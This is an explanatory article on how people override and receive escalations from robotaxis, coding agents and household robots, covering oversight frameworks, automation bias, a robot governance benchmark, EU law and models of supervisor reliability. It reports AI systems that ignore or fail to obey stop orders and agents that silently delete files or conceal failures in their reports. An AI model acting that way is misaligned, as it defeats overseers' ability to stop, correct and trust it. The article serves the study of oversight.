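# Human override and escalation: how well people supervise AI systems and robots

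## What override and escalation are, and what they need in order to work

Human override and escalation are two ways to move a decision from a machine to a person. In an override, a person stops, reverses or replaces what the machine is doing or has decided. In an escalation, the machine passes a decision to a person with more authority or knowledge. A first reviewer who sends a hard case to a senior colleague is also escalating. Process plants and airliners relied on both long before the current wave of AI, and some lawmakers now require them, as the European Union does for high-risk systems in its AI Act. The supervisor is the person whose job is to watch the system and step in, whatever their job title.

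Robotaxis and coding agents are good examples because people supervise each of them in both ways. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. Some companies still keep a human backup, called a safety driver, behind the wheel. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program built on a large language model that edits files and runs commands on a software developer's computer.

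### Who has to notice

If a robotaxi drifts towards a cyclist without warning and its safety driver grabs the wheel, that is an override, and it works because the driver noticed the problem. If a robotaxi with no driver meets an object in its lane that its software cannot classify, it can escalate by stopping and asking staff in an operations centre whether it is safe to drive over the object. The industry calls this service remote assistance, and it works because the car detected its own uncertainty. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle (AV) safety for about thirty years, separates human roles by whether the person or the automation has to spot the trouble. If the person has to spot it, the job is supervision. If the automation has to spot it and send a request, he calls the job "Decide & Approve". Once the request amounts to "what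 do I do now?", he calls it incident response, since the person must then solve an open problem instead of picking an answer.

An override fails when the person misses the problem, while an escalation fails when the machine is wrong but does not register any uncertainty, because then no request reaches the staff, however skilled they are. Futurism reported that in early 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any one time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or more than forty cars per person. Staff cannot watch every car at that ratio, so the cars have to detect problems themselves.

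Coding agents stop when users interrupt them and when they need input from users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude to classify the reasons for stopping in 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code and 500,000 turns that the program completed (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the program starts until it stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the program was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). When the program stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%); in 11% of cases it wanted approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the program may not stop at the right moments, and the figures don't measure how often a stop should have happened but did not.

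*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a stricter definition of escalation from software engineering: an interruption that routes the decision to a higher authority and resumes the agent's work only when that authority responds. An unanswered escalation therefore blocks the work. The higher authority can be a person, another agent with wider permissions, or an automated workflow, so the word "escalated" in a software log doesn't prove that a person saw the decision.

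An escalation needs a trigger. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists four kinds that an organisation can set in advance: the system's uncertainty passes a threshold, the situation is new, the stakes are high, or the agent has drifted off course over many steps. For a coding agent, a stakes trigger is the easiest to write ("always ask before deleting a database"). An uncertainty trigger is only as reliable as the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also trains its model to ask when a task is ambiguous, so part of the trigger is inside the model, and outsiders can't simply look it up in a list.

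### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about oversight also use a second pair of terms, which divides the cases differently. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that makes this distinction. The safety driver is on the loop, while the remote assistant is in the loop only for the one decision the car has sent them.

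By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action through a permission prompt. The user can also switch to automatic approval and interrupt the program when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that users move towards automatic approval as they gain experience and that they also interrupt more often, which it takes as a sign of active monitoring.

A program that requests permission for every action, harmless or not, pauses for a person's answer, as in an escalation, but its prompts don't indicate which actions are dangerous. The person still has to notice the danger, as in an override, and has to do so during a long run of harmless requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve.

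### Six steps that must all succeed

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and ask what each one needs. For monitoring, the cues must be available, and the supervisor must detect them and interpret them correctly. For intervening, the supervisor must be able to act, and a workable action must exist. With the decision and the machine's response added, this gives a chain:

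1. The problem shows.
2. Someone sees it.
3. That person understands it.
4. The person decides rightly.
5. The person acts.
6. The machine obeys, in time.

A chain of six fairly reliable steps is less reliable than any single step, and each step can fail in its own ways.

Some problems never become visible to the supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents that silently edit or delete files, and to agents whose reports conceal failures. A safety driver faces a milder version of this difficulty, because a car that has misread a red light looks just like one that has read it correctly until it should have started to brake.

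Noticing an AI system's mistakes takes time, and organisations often don't allow much. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

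A person can see the relevant evidence and still misread it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct because it had passed its automated tests, though passing tests does not prove that code is correct.

Next, the supervisor decides whether to override the system, and their incentives affect that decision. If overriding means filing a report afterwards, a supervisor who is unsure how to justify it may let a wrong output stand. The opposite mistake is a false override, which means overriding a system that was right.

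To intervene, a person needs authority, skill and a working control, but even these may not be enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. For example, a developer can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't unsend an email the agent sent to a customer.

Waymo's cars are unusual because the remote staff who answer their questions have no override in the ordinary sense. Futurism quotes the company as saying that these staff "provide advice which the system can decide to use or reject", and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) takes the same position in its title. The car's ability to reject advice protects passengers when a remote worker's advice is bad. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports one rare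 exception, which the company described to the US senator Ed Markey. Some staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, though this had never happened outside training.

Koopman argues, against what he describes as the industry's view, that a person who only gives a car advice still carries some responsibility for safety. There is no point in the car asking unless the answer could change what it does, so a careless answer can cause a crash. This argument seems hard to avoid even when the car may reject the advice, because the car asked for help when it could not work out what to do. Senator Markey's office says that a car with no safety driver needs far stricter safeguards on remote assistance than a car with one.

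### What oversight is for, and where it sits

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces risk, and they measure its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies bad behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person corrects the machine when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone.

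A safety driver who smoothly handles every handover the car requests may still miss every error the car makes without requesting one. Good joint performance is even harder to achieve than error detection, because each false override lowers it. A developer who rejects half of an agent's good edits to stop one bad one has detected the error, but might have done better working alone.

The same authors divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person such as the safety driver, or the developer who halts the agent, deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many cases and changes the system, as when engineers find that the cars keep misjudging one type of junction and retrain the software. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, and a compliance officer can order such a retraining. Escalation also runs between layers. A supervisor who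 lacks the power to address a risk can flag it to the people who can redesign the system. One person may also work in two layers at once. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI tool's report on one patient and also reports the pattern of errors to those responsible for the tool.

They turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two officially designated supervisors would each leave the work to the other. The exercise is evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but they did not test whether organisations that use it suffer less harm.

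### What the supervisor needs

An organisation can plan all these layers and still choose the wrong supervisor, or give the right one an impossible job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The supervisor needs causal power, meaning the power to change the outcome. A factory worker whose stop button doesn't work lacks it, and so does anyone whose objections the organisation ignores by default. A supervisor still has causal power when using it is costly or unpleasant, as with a button that halts an entire production line.

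Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. A developer who lets an agent write code in a language they have never learned may be unable to tell a good edit from a disastrous one, even if they hold every permission on the computer.

Self-control means that supervisors can direct their own attention and actions. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and a badly designed job can too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander.

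The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk. For example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system might deliberately overwrite high rankings for people of colour. That supervisor has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes the outcome worse. Conflicting duties can also make the outcome worse without any malice, for instance when a hiring manager must keep the process fair and also invite only the best-looking candidates.

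According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A safety driver who could not have seen the problem, or could not have stopped it, was therefore not morally responsible for stopping it, even if the employer's job description said otherwise. The account is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given job.

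### Automation bias, and the operator out of practice

A supervisor who starts with all four conditions can lose them because the machine works well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to direct attention elsewhere, and each week without a problem reinforces the habit. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called the result "learned carelessness". A person who sees the machine's answer before forming their own view also tends to pick out the facts that fit it.

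In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic paper on what automation does to its operators, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines both override and escalation. She wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over normal running. The operator had to watch the automatic system and, if it went wrong, either take over (an override) or call a more experienced colleague (an escalation).

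Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has to take over also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state, but someone who must take over in a hurry acts on minimal information. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Calling a colleague doesn't help if the colleague is also out of practice.

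Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. A harder underlying problem is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet expects the operator to check its work.

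She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her remedies included having operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. She thought the machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

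Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, and say that extended use wears down the judgement that oversight depends on. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. AI systems also vary in how closely they resemble the plants Bainbridge described. A coding agent can usually be paused without much trouble, so a rule that halts it whenever there is doubt delays the developer by a few minutes. A robotaxi in fast traffic is closer to her example of an aircraft in flight, which a person or a system has to keep stable while someone works out what has gone wrong.

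## Why an assessment should test override and escalation in several places

A stop command needs a different test in each setting, because a sudden halt is riskier for a robotaxi in fast traffic than for a coding agent. The same machine can also need a new test after a software update or a move to a new city, because a stop command or a request for help that worked before the change may fail after it.

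Organisations assess AI systems on several dimensions, such as safety, security, recovery from failure and accountability. They should test human override and escalation within several of these, because the person who has to act and the time they have change from one dimension to the next. If assessors instead treat human oversight as a separate dimension, they can easily satisfy it with a single piece of evidence, such as a working stop button or remote staff who answer a car's requests within seconds. But the cars may not request help when they should, and a button that works in the test yard may be out of reach at the customer's site.

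Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of robots in *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems). It measures what they call governance, which is whether a robot keeps to its permissions, recovers properly from failure, accepts human intervention and leaves a usable record. Most robot benchmarks instead measure how often a robot finishes its task. The seven dimensions of *EmbodiedGovBench* are unauthorised use of capabilities, drift in running conditions, recovery, portability of rules between contexts, safety of upgrades, human override, and completeness of the audit trail.

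The benchmark has a separate dimension for human override, but handing decisions to people also matters in other dimensions. The recovery measures include whether the robot escalates at the right moment. The portability measures include whether a move to a new context triggers a review when it should, and the audit measures include whether the records attribute each action to the right person. For authorised use, drift and upgrades, the main measures count violations and unnoticed changes, but not whether the robot asked anyone for help. An assessor using the benchmark would have to add a measure for this.

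### Where an override or an escalation can fail

In authorised use, escalation can fail at the request for permission. Qin and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that has to take a mug from the counter to the dining table. Another object hides the mug. The robot can open a cabinet, but the cabinet holds fragile things, and the rules require a supervisor's approval first. One robot opens the cabinet without asking and finishes the job. A second robot asks, receives approval after 1.2 seconds, opens the cabinet and also finishes. Both would get full marks on a test that counts finished tasks, but on the benchmark's score for authorised use, the first gets 0.58 and the second 1.0.

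To test this dimension, an assessor puts something useful behind a forbidden action and sees whether the machine asks. The kitchen example covers that half of the escalation, but not how well the supervisor judges the request. In 1.2 seconds a person can press a button, but can hardly consider why a robot looking for a mug on the counter wants to open a cabinet. The benchmark's answer key listed looking from another angle as one of the correct responses. A fuller test would sometimes send the supervisor a request that should be refused.

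When a sensor degrades or the network slows down, a machine may keep following a plan that no longer fits. To test for this, the assessor can degrade a camera in small steps and record when the machine slows down, stops or asks for help. A slow network can also defeat an override, because a remote supervisor sees the hazard late on video and sends the stop command even later. So the assessor should add delay to the link and check whether the stop command arrives in time.

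A robot may retry a failed grasp repeatedly without alerting anyone, or it may call a person each time it drops a spoon, until the person stops paying attention. An assessor can inject one fault, and then a second while the machine is still dealing with the first, to see how many times it retries before calling for help. Recovery from the override itself also needs a test. If a developer interrupts a coding agent halfway through restructuring a database, the database may be in a worse state than if the agent had never started or had finished. The assessor can interrupt the agent at a dozen different points and check each time whether the data is intact.

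A new site has different people and may have different rules. A robot that learned in one building that it was allowed to enter any open door might do the same in a hospital. Even if it correctly asks for a decision, the request may go to a head office where everyone is asleep, or to a local night manager who has no authority to answer it. A trial with the new site's staff on the night shift would reveal these problems, but repeating the laboratory test would not.

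A software update can unintentionally change when a machine asks for help. Rerunning a fixed set of override and escalation cases after every update is an effective way to catch such changes. Supervisors may also misjudge the updated machine because they learned how the old version behaved. To check this, an assessor can show them a few situations, ask what the updated machine will do in each, and compare their answers with what it does.

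Accountability depends on records of who decided what. To test those records, the assessor can stage some escalations, give an outsider only the logs, and ask them whether a person or another program approved each action and what information the approver had. If the outsider can't tell, an accident investigator working from the same kind of logs won't be able to either.

The people a system affects are often not the people who supervise it. When an algorithm ranks a jobseeker low, the jobseeker needs someone else to reverse the decision, and laws often provide for this with a right to human review afterwards. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that this right puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. An organisation can test its review process by submitting appeals against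 decisions it knows to be wrong, then measuring how many its reviewers correct and how long they take. It should also ask a sample of affected people whether they knew they could appeal. For a delivery robot, the equivalent test is whether a pedestrian whose path it blocks can stop it or reach someone who can.

These failures also combine. Qin and colleagues give the example of a late override that turns one robot's recoverable mistake into a breakdown across a whole fleet. The benchmark's separate check of the basic stop command is still useful, but it can't replace the other checks.

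### Four simulated robots and 125 scenarios

Qin and colleagues tried the benchmark in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. They ran 25 scenarios for each of five dimensions: authorised use, drift, recovery, upgrades and human override. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action could satisfy every rule, for instance because two policies contradicted each other. They did not test portability between contexts.

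The comparison covered four systems. A task-only planner chooses whatever action seems most likely to finish the job. A feasibility planner, modelled on the earlier system SayCan, has a language model propose actions and picks the one the robot seems most able to carry out. A code-writing planner, modelled on Code as Policies, writes small programs that chain the robot's skills together. A rule-checking planner adds checks on permissions, drift and software versions to the task-only planner, and logs its decisions.

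In the override scenarios, a simulated supervisor interrupted the task to stop the robot, change its instructions or end a chain of actions.

| | Feasibility planner | Task-only planner | Code-writing planner | Rule-checking planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides detected | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Overrides obeyed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Tasks finished in the override scenarios | 100% | 100% | 92% | 52% |
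| Tasks finished in all 125 scenarios | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 69.6% |
| Overall governance score | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The feasibility planner and the task-only planner have no way to detect an override, so they finished every task. Their perfect record is a bad sign, because some of the orders they ignored were orders to stop. The rule-checking planner's 52% completion rate partly reflects correct behavior, because a robot that stops when told to should leave some tasks unfinished.

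The code-writing planner detected 14 of the 25 overrides and obeyed 10, so in at least four cases it detected the supervisor's order but did not comply. An assessor who checked only whether the planner detected the order would have passed those cases. The same planner also detected 88% of the changes in the drift scenarios but adapted to only 56%.

In the upgrade scenarios, the rule-checking planner detected every upgrade and never broke the new permissions, but it scored only 0.32 for adapting its plans to them. A robot that detects a change in its software but can't work out a new plan should ask someone, and the upgrade measures do not record whether the planner did.

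### Averages and minimum thresholds

The overall score is the average of four group scores, which cover authorised use, recovery (with drift), change (upgrades and portability) and accountability (override and audit). For the feasibility planner, which detected no override at all, the sum is:

(0.87 + 1.00 + 0.52 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.72

That puts it above the code-writing planner, which detected more than half of them, so a buyer choosing by overall score would pick the robot that can't hear its supervisor.

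The 1.00 for recovery is part of the explanation. All four systems scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on the recovery scenarios, which raised every average without distinguishing the systems. Without those scenarios, the feasibility planner's average falls to 0.63. Qin and colleagues accept that the scenarios were too easy, because a robot that blindly retries rarely breaks a rule in them.

The formula for the accountability group is another cause, because none of its six equally weighted terms measures the share of overrides that the robot detected or obeyed. The closest is override latency, the time a response takes. The group makes up a quarter of the overall score, so this term makes up about 4%. In the override scenarios, the two systems that never responded have a recorded latency of 0.000, the best possible value. If the formula uses these zeros unchanged, it gives a robot that never responds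 full marks for speed.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Qin and colleagues tried three sets of weights, and the order of the four systems stayed the same. With extra weight on authorised use, the feasibility planner's overall score rose to 0.79. They treat the stable order as a strength of the benchmark, which it is for comparing systems. But one of their principles is that bad events should be "penalized, not averaged away", and this kind of average does average them away. They do advise readers to look at the separate dimensions first and treat the overall score as secondary.

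An assessor could set a minimum result for obeying overrides and fail any system below it, whatever its other marks. Three of the four systems here would fail any reasonable minimum. For functions that serve as a last line of defence, a minimum seems better than an average, since a good audit trail can't undo a collision. Averages are still useful for choosing among the systems that pass.

A robot that stops too readily can meet a minimum score for obeying stop orders, so the assessor also needs to set a limit on needless stops and requests. Qin and colleagues similarly say that a system should not score well by refusing everything. A small test can't support a strict threshold. If the scenarios were independent draws from real use, 25 successes in 25 trials would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 11%. Showing a failure rate below 1% would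 take about 300 successes in a row.

There are stronger reasons not to treat the results as facts about real robots. The feasibility and code-writing planners are simplified imitations of the systems they represent. The supervisors are simulated too, so the override scenarios test whether a machine obeys an order, not whether a person would have given it in time. The benchmark's developers wrote the policy tables that decide which actions count as legal, and no independent expert has checked them yet. The developers have also published a series of papers proposing robot software with built-in governance, and a benchmark like this favours that kind of software. They added the two imitation systems partly to answer the complaint that the test was circular. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that a higher score predicts fewer incidents after deployment. The arithmetic still holds despite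 these limits, because averaging would cause the same problem with real robots.

### What the rules require

Legal duties mostly work like minimum thresholds, because a company can't make up for a missing stop function with excellent logs. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text of the main oversight duty in the EU's AI Act. The company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Its overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

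An organisation using remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match can do a great deal of harm in these settings.

Article 14 covers several of the dimensions above. Spotting anomalies falls under changed conditions, and halting the system in a safe state falls under recovery. But the article does not require a system to ask for help, and it does not mention software updates or a move to a new site. It requires that supervisors be "enabled" to spot anomalies and halt the system "as appropriate and proportionate", but sets no share of errors that they must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*,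 find that the Act explicitly mentions automation bias but divides responsibility for it unevenly between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer sets the supervisors' workload and targets, which probably matter more.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system already on the market before its date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An update that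 changes the design this much can therefore make the legal duty of oversight apply to an older system, which is another reason to retest after updates.

Robots that count as machinery follow a separate route. The 2026 law removed machinery from the products that must meet the AI Act's full high-risk rules directly, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself takes effect on 20 January 2027, and its own safety requirements include rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

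The 2026 law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the main grounds for classing AI in a product as high-risk. AI that its provider intends only for user assistance, performance or convenience no longer automatically counts as one. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, this applies only if the AI's failure would not create health or safety risks. Because the classification depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose, an assessor shouldn't take the absence of a legal duty as evidence that a robot needs no supervisor.

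The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Qin and colleagues describe its emphasis as measuring and managing risk across a system's whole life. That emphasis favours repeated testing after updates and moves over a single check before launch. But the framework is voluntary, so it encourages measurement without requiring it. The EU rules will require oversight but leave a similar gap, because they don't say how well it must work.

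### Green's objection

All of this assumes that better rules and tests lead to better oversight, but Green argues that oversight rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government use of algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and found three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

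The first kind is easy to evade by adding a person who approves everything. The second and third assume that people can tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and Green argues that most of the evidence is against this. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the score recommended for release. They were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

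Green also concludes that if people can't supervise a system well, a rule requiring them to do so gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system. The rule also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers, though the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considered the leaders who bought the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

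He also finds a contradiction in court rulings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Green proposes that an agency should justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would test members of the public in a laboratory first, because this is quick and does no harm, and then test the officials who would use the system. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case before the system went into use. Once it was in use, the agency would keep tracking overrides, for example to check for racial disparities. Green does not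 want to remove the human and let the algorithm decide. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would not use an algorithm at all.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the evidence is mixed. Green acknowledges that staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of its errors. He also thinks some designs help, such as asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. He found that none of the policies he surveyed defined meaningful oversight, but Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective supervisor go some way towards a definition.

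His evidence also comes mostly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge sees no immediate sign that such a prediction is wrong, but a safety driver can see the car heading for a cyclist, and can be right to take over without being a better driver than the car on average. So his conclusion applies best to systems that score and rank people, and less well to robots whose mistakes are visible in time to act. A robot's supervisor who can't see the mistake, or has no time to act on it, is in much the same position as the judge.

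The burden of proof is harder to settle. In doubtful cases, Green makes human decision-making the default until experiments show that adding the algorithm improves results. But he also cites studies in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants. If those studies are right, waiting for proof also harms the people whom unaided officials misjudge in the meantime. Green answers that accuracy isn't the only concern, because decisions about individuals often involve weighing aims that no prediction covers. How much proof to demand therefore depends partly on how bad the existing human decisions are, so an agency should measure those too.

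The European Commission's draft guidelines would close one of the loopholes Green describes. Legal 500 reports that, under the draft, a company could not escape the "high-risk" label by putting a person in the decision process. Human oversight is a duty that comes with the label. This would remove one incentive to add a token supervisor, but it would not address supervisors who try to do the job and can't, so Green's demand for experiments still stands.

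Green's objection applies to a long assessment as much as to a short one. An organisation could fill in seven headings on paper and gain more false reassurance than it would from one, so each heading needs a test that the system can fail. Override tests also cannot settle whether an organisation should use the system at all. Green observes that perfect supervision of a surveillance tool would make it harder to oppose, because critics could no longer point to its errors.

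## What the models of supervision predict

Green wants agencies to show by experiment that people can oversee an algorithm. Such an experiment is easier to design if the organisation knows which quantities matter, and a few simple mathematical models help with that. They can't show how good a particular supervisor is, but they show the combined effect of quantities such as the number of steps in an override, the share of requests that are dangerous, and the length of a call. The results are often worse than people would guess. The worked examples below use invented numbers, except where the text names a source.

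### The chain of steps

An override depends on a chain of six steps, from the problem showing to the machine obeying in time. Suppose that the problem has already shown, so that five steps remain. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

If an override takes five independent steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the override works 59% of the time, even though each step would look good if tested separately. If the problem also isn't visible in one case out of ten, the figure drops to 53%. For the five steps to work 90% of the time overall, each would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

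The same multiplication shows which improvements would help most. Suppose that four steps each succeed 99% of the time, but the supervisor understands the problem only half the time. The override then works 48% of the time. Perfecting the four reliable steps would raise this to only 50%, while raising the supervisor's understanding from 50% to 75% would raise it to 72%. A company that keeps improving its stop button may therefore gain little if the button is already reliable.

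The steps are independent if success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This often isn't true, because one cause can affect several steps. A tired supervisor is more likely to miss a problem, misread it and react late. Suppose a supervisor is alert on half of their shifts, with 99% success at each of five steps, and tired on the other half, with 81%. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time on average. But the override works 95% of the time on alert shifts and 35% of the time on tired ones, which averages 65%. This is higher than the 59% that independent steps would give, but it overstates how well the override works on tired shifts. In general, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time can give an overall success rate anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, to 90%, if all five always fail together.

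Time spent on one step can also leave too little for the next. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) assume that a person needs 5 to 8 seconds to take control of a car safely. If a collision is ten seconds away and a remote supervisor spends four seconds confirming the danger, the remaining six may not be enough.

The benefit of adding a second checker depends on whether the two people make independent errors. If each independently misses 20% of dangerous cases, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same cases because they look at the same misleading screen, 20% still get past both. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes laboratory work in which searching in pairs did not improve detection of rare targets. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, but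 they could make the same error if both judged it from the same blurred photograph.

### Telling dangerous requests from harmless ones

The chain counts only dangerous cases, so a supervisor who stops everything would score perfectly on it. To judge a supervisor, an organisation also needs to know how many harmless actions they stop. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, covers both dangerous and harmless cases. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in an AI system's output. They distinguish sensitivity, or how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias, or how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. A supervisor's bias can be described as a threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they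 step in.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with a memory test. One person correctly recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also half of the new ones. The first person gets more answers right (84% against 74%), but both have the same sensitivity under the theory. Their results differ because the second person needs less evidence to say yes. In the model, old and new faces each produce a feeling of familiarity that varies along a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and it is 2.0 for both people.

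Suppose a coding agent sends 10,000 permission requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A supervisor who catches 80% of the dangerous requests and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones will stop 80 dangerous requests and 495 harmless ones. Only 80 of those 575 stops, about one in seven, are justified. If half of the requests were dangerous, 94% of the same supervisor's stops would be justified. An organisation can therefore learn little about a supervisor's skill from the share of justified stops unless it also knows how common dangerous requests are.

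When errors are rare, approving every request looks like the better policy. The supervisor in this example makes 515 mistakes, while someone who approves every request without reading it makes 100. The table also includes a supervisor with the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 2.5) who sets the threshold to minimize mistakes.

| | Original threshold | Fewest mistakes | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
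| Dangerous requests stopped (of 100) | 80 | 27 | 0 |
| Harmless requests stopped (of 9,900) | 495 | 10 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | 515 | 83 | 100 |

There are 99 harmless requests for every dangerous one. To make the fewest mistakes, the supervisor should step in only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one. Few requests meet that threshold, so 73 dangerous ones go through. Even a skilled and attentive supervisor therefore has a good reason to approve almost everything if their employer counts every mistake equally.

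The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad, and the theory can take this into account. The original threshold is the best one if letting a dangerous request through is about 36 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. That ratio seems reasonable for a request to delete a company's customer records. But the developer who stops a harmless request is delayed immediately, while the harm from a missed danger may come weeks later and fall on someone else. A developer who considered only the consequences for themselves would therefore choose a laxer threshold than the company would.

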